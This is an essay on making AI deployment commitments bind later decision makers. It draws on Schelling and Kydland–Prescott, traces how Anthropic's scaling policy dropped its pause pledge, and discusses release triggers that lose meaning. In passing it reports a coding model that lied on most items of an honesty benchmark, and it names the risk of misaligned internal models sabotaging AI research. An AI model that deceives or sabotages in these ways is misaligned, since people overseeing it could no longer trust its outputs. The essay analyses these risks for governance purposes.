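# Designing AI deployment commitments that stay binding across generations of decision makers

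## What these commitments are and why they must outlast the people who make them

An AI deployment commitment is a promise not to release or expand an AI capability until stated conditions are met. The company that builds the model usually makes the promise, and the conditions usually concern safeguards, such as security against theft of the model or evidence that users cannot get dangerous help from it. Developers began publishing these commitments in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this general kind, nine of which included conditions for halting a deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

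A company gives up little when it makes these promises, because the capability they restrain does not exist yet. Keeping them requires sacrifice later, when other people may be in charge or the same people may face different pressures. Trust law and constitutional law are relevant to AI commitments because they have dealt for centuries with rules that must bind successors.

### What counts as a commitment

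Company documents often mix commitments with forecasts and statements of intent, which can look similar. A company whose forecast ("we expect to have strong safeguards by next year") turns out wrong has not broken a commitment. A statement of intent describes what a company plans now, and the company may change that plan at any time. The calls for restraint that several developers made in 2026 are statements of intent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. Each call was conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical, verifiable terms. None specified what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would judge, so outsiders could not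 show that a company was in breach.

An internal policy is harder to distinguish from a commitment, because its triggers and conditions may be just as precise. It governs the staff, but the managers who wrote it can rewrite it. Most published safety frameworks are commitments within internal policies. California's Senate Bill 53 puts them partly outside managers' control by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the company still chooses the thresholds.

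The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) argues in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that a promise needs a second party who can insist on performance or waive it. A promise to oneself is only a vow, and the law ignores vows because the person who makes one can release himself whenever he likes. A safety policy on a company's website reads like a promise to the public, but it is a vow to the extent that no one in particular can insist on it, and whether anyone can is often unclear.

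### The if-then form

Most deployment commitments take the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place first". A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, works through the example of a model that can give expert advice on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, meaning the measured capability that brings the conditions into force, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance (the primer suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

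Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would give a group of novices the model and some basic equipment, then compare how many succeeded with a control group that lacked the model, but nobody can run it. Developers instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more often, sets of biology and chemistry questions, which are cheap to run but can mainly show that a model is well short of the trigger. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest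 the capability is near. The scheme appeals partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

This form of commitment spread quickly. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a voluntary agreement at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. They also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly.

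### Who decides, and for how long

A generation of decision makers is the set of people who hold authority over a commitment at one time. In a company, it includes the executives who run it, the board that can dismiss them and the owners who choose the board. Outside the company, it includes regulators, who can forbid a release, and legislatures, which can change what all the others are allowed to do. Each group turns over on its own schedule, and a change in any of them may lead people to reconsider the commitment.

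Some decision makers have more power over these commitments than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. If that is right, commitments at both companies depend most on each generation of executives, who also feel commercial pressure most directly.

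Governments can be just as short-lived. The British government that co-hosted the Seoul summit lost office within two months. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK announcement that 27 nations would work on shared risk thresholds, now carries a banner attributing it to the former Sunak administration. A commitment meant to last twenty years would span five American presidential terms.

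The texts change even faster. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Commitments can also change while the same people are in charge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic and Sam Altman ran OpenAI throughout that period. A commitment therefore has to bind the people who made it a year or two later, as well as their successors.

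### Why a sensible promise becomes unattractive

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best for someone when they make it is no longer best for them when the time comes to carry it out. Schelling gives a personal example, in which a traveller asks for a hotel room without a television to stop himself from watching the late film, which he knows he will want to do. Schelling treats the traveller's present and later preferences as if they belonged to two selves who take turns in command.

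Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the same problem arises without weakness of will, even for a perfectly rational government whose goals never change. Suppose the government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, and announces that it won't build dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the government's best remaining choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

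The algebra shows where the fault lies. Take two periods. Let S be society's objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the policy in the second. A government choosing π₂ when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled and sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, has a further term on the left:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. The two plans agree only if the term is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that the disagreement does not come from short-sightedness. A later policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly still has no reason to count an effect that lies in the past.

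For an AI developer, x₁ is what other people did because they believed the promise. Legislators may have held back a stricter bill, a rival may have matched the safeguards, or a researcher may have taken a job. When a model reaches the trigger, the company already has those benefits but has yet to make the sacrifices the promise requires. A new chief executive who honestly weighs only what happens from that day on will see a strong case for release. Reputation is a reason to keep the promise, since a company that breaks one will find it harder to convince people of the next, but that only helps if the company expects to need their belief later more than it needs the release now.

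Writing the promise in if-then form does not solve this problem. Economists count conditional plans as rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it sets those responses in advance. An if-then commitment is such a rule, and it becomes difficult to keep when its condition is met.

The usual remedy is precommitment, often illustrated by Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster made this image famous, but in *Ulises revisitado* he concedes that he took the idea of a society binding itself too seriously. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too strong, but nearer the truth than the opposite view.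 The French assembly that in 1791 barred the king from bringing troops near the legislature was binding the king, and a 51% majority that expects to shrink, and so requires 67% to undo its work, is binding its opponents. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that Ulysses was already a captain whose crew obeyed him, whereas a people writing its first constitution has no such authority to start from.

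One of Elster's objections loses much of its force when applied to a company. Elster doubts that a society can bind itself tightly because, international bodies aside, nothing outside it can enforce the commitment. A company has courts, regulators and contracting parties outside it, and it has a chain of command before it makes any promise. Seip's point still applies in full, because a board that binds its successors is binding other people, who will know more about the technology than it did. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and Schelling worried that the wrong self might act first and use the law to entrench itself. An earlier decision is not necessarily wiser, so the case for letting the earlier board prevail has to rest on its having decided before there was money at stake.

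### The arithmetic of survival

If a commitment has the same chance p of being repealed each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% a year, about 36% of commitments last 20 years and about 8% last 50. At 1%, about 61% last 50. The half-life is roughly 13.5 years at the 5% rate and 69 years at the 1% rate, so small differences in the yearly rate have large effects over time. The number of bodies that can repeal a commitment on their own also matters. If three bodies each have an independent 5% chance of repealing it each year, the combined rate is about 14% a year, and only about 5% of commitments last 20 years.

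However, a constant rate is a poor model of real commitments, because the pressure to repeal peaks when the commitment starts to be burdensome. Suppose the risk of repeal is 1% in each of nineteen quiet years and 57% in the one year when a model reaches the commitment's trigger. The chance of surviving all twenty years is 36%, the same as with a steady 5% risk. But an observer during the quiet years would think the commitment nearly safe, even though it is more likely than not to fail in the year it is needed. Years of compliance before the trigger are therefore weak evidence about what happens after it.

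The recent record fits this pattern. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, models crossed thresholds that their own developers judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines, with some citing competitors. The timing does not prove that approaching the red lines caused these changes, because legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also near and companies were revising their frameworks anyway.

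These failures are also linked. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. The clause addresses a real worry that careful developers will lose to careless ones. But it also lets one defection release several companies at once, so a dozen similar commitments may offer much less protection than a dozen independent ones.

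### Four ways to fail

Repeal is the most visible failure, since anyone can compare the old text with the new one. It is harder to notice when a commitment loses its meaning because circumstances have changed and its wording has not. A later team could then follow every word and still release what the commitment was meant to prevent. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, as METR quotes it, measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that somebody will have to reconstruct as 2021 recedes.

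It is sometimes right to release people from a commitment when circumstances change. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever he smokes, and who then learns that he is terminally ill or that someone has developed harmless tobacco. Enforcing the penalty would no longer help anyone, but any exception that would release him will also tempt people who just want a cigarette. Schelling leaves open whether anyone can design a way out of a commitment that was valuable only because it had no way out.

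The last failure is non-enforcement, where the commitment is still in place and its meaning is clear, but nobody has both the power and the motive to make the promisor comply. Schelling observes that if a man vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, no one will bother to make him do them. There are already examples in AI. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was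 still urging Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) to produce one.

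## How Anthropic's pause commitment was withdrawn

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other developer had a similar policy. The policy's central promise was that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Every version is public, so anyone can compare them clause by clause.

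### What the commitment required

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to defeat. Before Anthropic could deploy it, world-class experts had to try and fail to get it to help with catastrophic misuse. Anthropic wrote in bold type that following this scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply.

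The policy also set out how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give warning while the model was still some way short of the next level. If a model failed a test and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the danger was real, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was a sensible precaution against time inconsistency, because a company that has budgeted for a pause has less reason to avoid one.

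The rules for amending the policy were much shorter. The board of directors could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. From version 2.0 onwards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, proposed the changes and resolved unintentional ambiguities in the text. No version has required a waiting period, a larger majority or the consent of anyone beyond the board.

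### How the escape clause grew

Version 1.0 had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor having weak safeguards did not count as such an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out treating a model as less dangerous because other companies' models were dangerous too, saying this would encourage a race to the bottom.

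Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pause but put a much wider escape clause in a footnote. The clause no longer required another developer to be a bad actor, only that it had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk, so it might lower its safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government first.

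The reasoning Anthropic had rejected in 2023 was now grounds for an exception, and the company did little to publicize the change. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The change log at the end of the policy lists eleven notable changes, but not the wider escape clause.

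Anthropic also loosened other terms as they became inconvenient. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days late, according to the update log that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, and version 2.0 then doubled the interval between rounds to six months. The company explained that rushing made the tests worse. According to the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for each change and added some new capability thresholds over the same period, but all three changes made the policy easier to comply with.

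Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no escape clause of the old kind because it contains few commitments that would need one. It divides safeguards into two sets. Anthropic plans to maintain the first set, mostly the ASL-3 protections it already had, whatever other companies do. The second set contains the safeguards Anthropic believes the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now in the second set.

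Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that this reverses the starting position. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Who reaches a threshold first also matters less. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer had reached a threshold first or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to reach it and carry on if others are close behind.

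### The argument for making commitments conditional

Anthropic's argument starts from the premise that the total risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, which is hard to dispute. One company's pause removes only that company's share of the risk, and less if its customers move to a rival.

The next premise is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This prediction depends on how far behind the rivals are and how they would react, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible warning,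 and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing.

In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that the higher safety levels are very hard for one company to meet alone and might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause that might last for years. The pause had begun as a backstop, but by 2026 it looked like the probable result of keeping the policy.

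Anthropic also argues that a pause would no longer persuade anyone, because the evidence about its models is too ambiguous. By early 2026 the models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not show that the risk was low, though passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished.

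The last premise concerns honesty. A company has a strong reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to stop work. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. According to the update log, Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Although it concluded that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

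The danger of falling behind careless rivals justifies an exception for that case, but version 2.0 already had one. Karnofsky thinks it would not obviously have been wrong for Anthropic to keep the old policy until it needed this escape clause, but he objects that staff would have been working to two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, and fears it would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that such a clause rewards a company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk is small, even when it isn't.

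The point about honesty is the most relevant to designing commitments, because it applies to any if-then commitment in which the same company judges whether the trigger has been reached and bears the consequences if it has. Making the consequences less severe reduces the temptation to judge dishonestly, and so would letting somebody else judge. Anthropic mainly made the consequences less severe, though it also began to experiment with outside review.

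### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He defends the withdrawal on the grounds that the policy was never meant to be a fixed promise and that the board could always revise it. He says he did not intend such policies to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to create more agreement about the risks.

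He thinks the policy succeeded in part. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions through prompting, needed work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes the defences would be weaker without the policy. But he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed. People asked to meet an unreasonable requirement tend to follow its wording without serving its purpose, and a requirement can also misdirect effort. He worries that concentrating on preventing the theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

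Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for this. He wants a policy that is hard to change for bad reasons and easy to change for good ones. But under the amendment procedure, the same board vote is enough in either case.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the fullest case against the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is glad that Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy when it became awkward. But he calls the change a broken promise because people had relied on the old policy, and he collects statements by Anthropic's staff that encouraged them to. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to the sentence in bold type and suggested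 that the critic had not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, writing that much of the text of version 1.0, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. He also agreed that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety. Most of this evidence is quotations and recollections from an online argument, but Thomas's account is more credible because he was speaking against his own side. If he is right, Anthropic had already gained from other people's trust in the promise by the time it reconsidered whether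 keeping it was worthwhile, as Kydland and Prescott's model would predict.

The two sides disagree less about the policy than about whether Anthropic should answer for changing it. Habryka calls the old version unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also thinks a company that breaks a promise should be held to account. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, denies that the change was a U-turn and told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

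Anyone who relied on version 1.0 had good reason to think that competition alone would not release Anthropic from its commitment to pause, because the company had said almost exactly that. From October 2024, a careful reader could see that it might. But even under version 2.0, pausing was the rule and a rival's recklessness was the exception, so version 3.0 was more than a clarification, despite Karnofsky's point that the policy was always revisable. In Schelling's terms, however, the commitment was closer to a vow than a promise, since none of the people who relied on it could insist that Anthropic keep it.

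### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 put several undertakings in place of the single commitment to pause. They differ most in whether they can delay a model.

| Undertaking | What Anthropic agreed to do | Can it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards | Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3 | Unclear, because the policy does not specify what happens if they fail |
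| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish safety goals and grade its own progress | No |
| Risk Reports | Every three to six months, publish an assessment of overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | Only if the people who must approve the report refuse |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it makes the argument or loses the lead |
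| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| One rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any customer sees them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that rivals' models make the added risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

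Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating research and the public version is heavily redacted. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, it has instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, saying that some of the material is too sensitive to share more widely.

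The Roadmap relies on embarrassment to hold Anthropic to its goals, which the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky expects annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide much of the pressure that the threat of a pause once did, and argues that people work harder towards a goal they think they can reach. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two goals, one of them to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is easier than making it succeed, so this is only slight evidence that the method works.

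The policy requires delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when every close rival is careful. It does not require delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic expects and the reason it gave for rewriting the policy. Version 3.1 added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described it as a clarification that changed nothing of substance.

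In that close race, the only formal check on the executives is that they need approval from the board and the trust, either of which can refuse. This check does not bind the board, which could amend the policy to remove the requirement for the trust's approval and would only have to consult the trust first. People outside the company have even less recourse. Anthropic calls the scaling policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break a statute such as California's SB 53.

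Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so in breach of an explicit promise would have drawn far more attention than publishing a frank report. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that nobody will follow. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. They complain that the company still largely assesses its own work. They suggest it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval for every model above a certain capability, without giving up much.

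### Pledges at other companies

Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without adopting the reports that came with it. By July 2026, three of Anthropic's rivals had also weakened or voided their pause pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the index, a panel of outside experts grades each company on its published policies and its answers to a questionnaire.

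This method works well for finding out whether a pledge has changed, because the old and new texts can be compared, and Anthropic's own texts confirm the finding. It works much less well for explaining why the pledge changed. Four companies might have moved together because the others followed Anthropic, or because all of them faced the same competition. "Weakened or voided" is also a broad category. It would include both Anthropic's October 2024 footnote, which most readers overlooked, and the February 2026 rewrite, which made headlines.

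Anthropic's case is unusually clear because many of the usual explanations for a broken commitment do not apply. No new owner or management had taken over. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, was chief executive when the company made the promise and when it withdrew it 29 months later, and Kaplan, another founder, defended the withdrawal in public. The company's rules let the board rewrite the policy, so the company could withdraw the promise without breaking those rules or getting anyone else's consent.

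## Release conditions that keep their meaning as AI changes

Anthropic had to rewrite its policy to drop the pause. A commitment can also fail even if its text never changes, because its wording no longer describes the danger its drafters had in mind. This loss of meaning is a mismatch between the AI systems the wording covers and those the drafters would have wanted it to cover.

A release condition can be worded to cover too much or too little. Covering too little is more dangerous, but a condition that covers too much holds back harmless models, and people learn to treat it as a nuisance. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running. A year later, Anthropic decided that those abilities, at the level it had set, did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a trigger for further testing instead.

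### Terms that nobody defined

Some release conditions use terms that never had a clear meaning. Anthropic's early policies referred to ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. Anthropic later dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Williams and Freund write that the ASL-4 standards were "never clearly defined" before version 3.0 removed them. But they equate the security standard with RAND's Security Level 4, which describes protection against theft by states, so at least that half of ASL-4 had a reference point outside the company.

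Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models will need. Anthropic may be right that any list written in 2023 would have been poor. But when a commitment leaves a term undefined, whoever defines it later makes the decision, and by then the model may be nearly finished and have a launch date. With a mediocre default that applied until someone replaced it, the people who wanted weaker controls would have had to argue for them.

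An ambiguity in a commitment may also surface only when the commitment has to be applied. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as having high capability in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher draws on the work of The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, and writes that this classification should have required safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. On OpenAI's reading, then, nobody could show that a model had met the condition for requiring safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both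 thought the original wording was clear.

### Measures that stop measuring

A test can distinguish between models only while their scores lie between its floor and its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. If a developer in 2020 had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 95%, it would never have had to supply them. A trigger at 85% would have been met in 2023, but it would not have distinguished between the models that followed.

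Anthropic ran into this with its quick biology tests, which its models had mostly passed by early 2026. In October 2024, it had already stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. This lets the company use the best test available, but outsiders can check a score against a limit much more easily than they can check an argument.

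Combining many tests helps with saturation. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. A model can skip some tests and still get a score, so harder tests can replace those that every model passes, and the scale stays useful longer than any single test. But it still measures general ability, and somebody has to decide which score is dangerous.

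### Systems the wording misses

xAI's risk framework of August 2025 contained an unusually crisp limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

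That excuse is weak if the limit was meant to prevent loss of control. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, often with nobody watching each step, so its dishonesty may matter more than a chatbot's. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher puts at 49%, just inside the limit. A score that close could reflect real improvement or training that targeted the score.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this problem famous in 1958 with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Making one part of a rule precise doesn't make the rest precise. Nobody disputed what 50% meant, but there was an argument over what counted as a model under the limit, which xAI settled in its own favour.

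Internal use is a larger gap, because a condition on "release" does not restrict a model that only the company's staff can use, however dangerous it is. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model to arise first inside AI companies, where a model may help train its successors and produce the evidence about their safety. Its current policy requires a published analysis within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed. But Anthropic makes that finding itself, and the requirement does not stop it from using the model. A commitment meant to cover this danger would have to treat internal use as deployment, and treat giving a model more autonomy or access as an expansion of that deployment.

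### Baselines that move

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has had five wordings in 21 months. The first, in Version 2.0 (October 2024), covered models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower one covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold in February 2026, along with a commitment to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic revised it again in April and July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

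A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, it would grow by a factor of 9², or 81, in a doubled year.

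It is hard to decide what to compare the new rate with. For a model to cross the threshold this way, Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose the fastest sustained rate without that help was 10 units a year. Chips then become scarce and easy ideas run out, so people alone would now manage 4 units, but AI raises the total to 12. That is triple what people would manage alone but only 1.2 times the old record, so the model has not crossed the threshold by this route.

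The July revision settled that point deliberately. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is a reason to expect more steady progress. This is coherent, but it makes the threshold depend on chip supply and hiring as well as on what the model can do. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate every year, because once AI contributes to all research, nobody can observe the rate of progress without it. Using a fixed period for comparison, as version 3.0 did with 2018–2024, keeps the baseline from changing, but that period becomes more distant over time, as does OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk.

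### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that would apply across companies. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a common measure of progress. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they would give competitors a clearer view of its position. A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles: there should be evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

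Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 10 represents the same uncertainty as a fair choice among ten tokens. Lower is better, so a limit would forbid training any model whose perplexity fell below a certain figure.

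Pre-training perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number, it saturates more slowly than an exam, and developers already track it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a simple limit on it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They think such a limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it gives a concrete figure to check.

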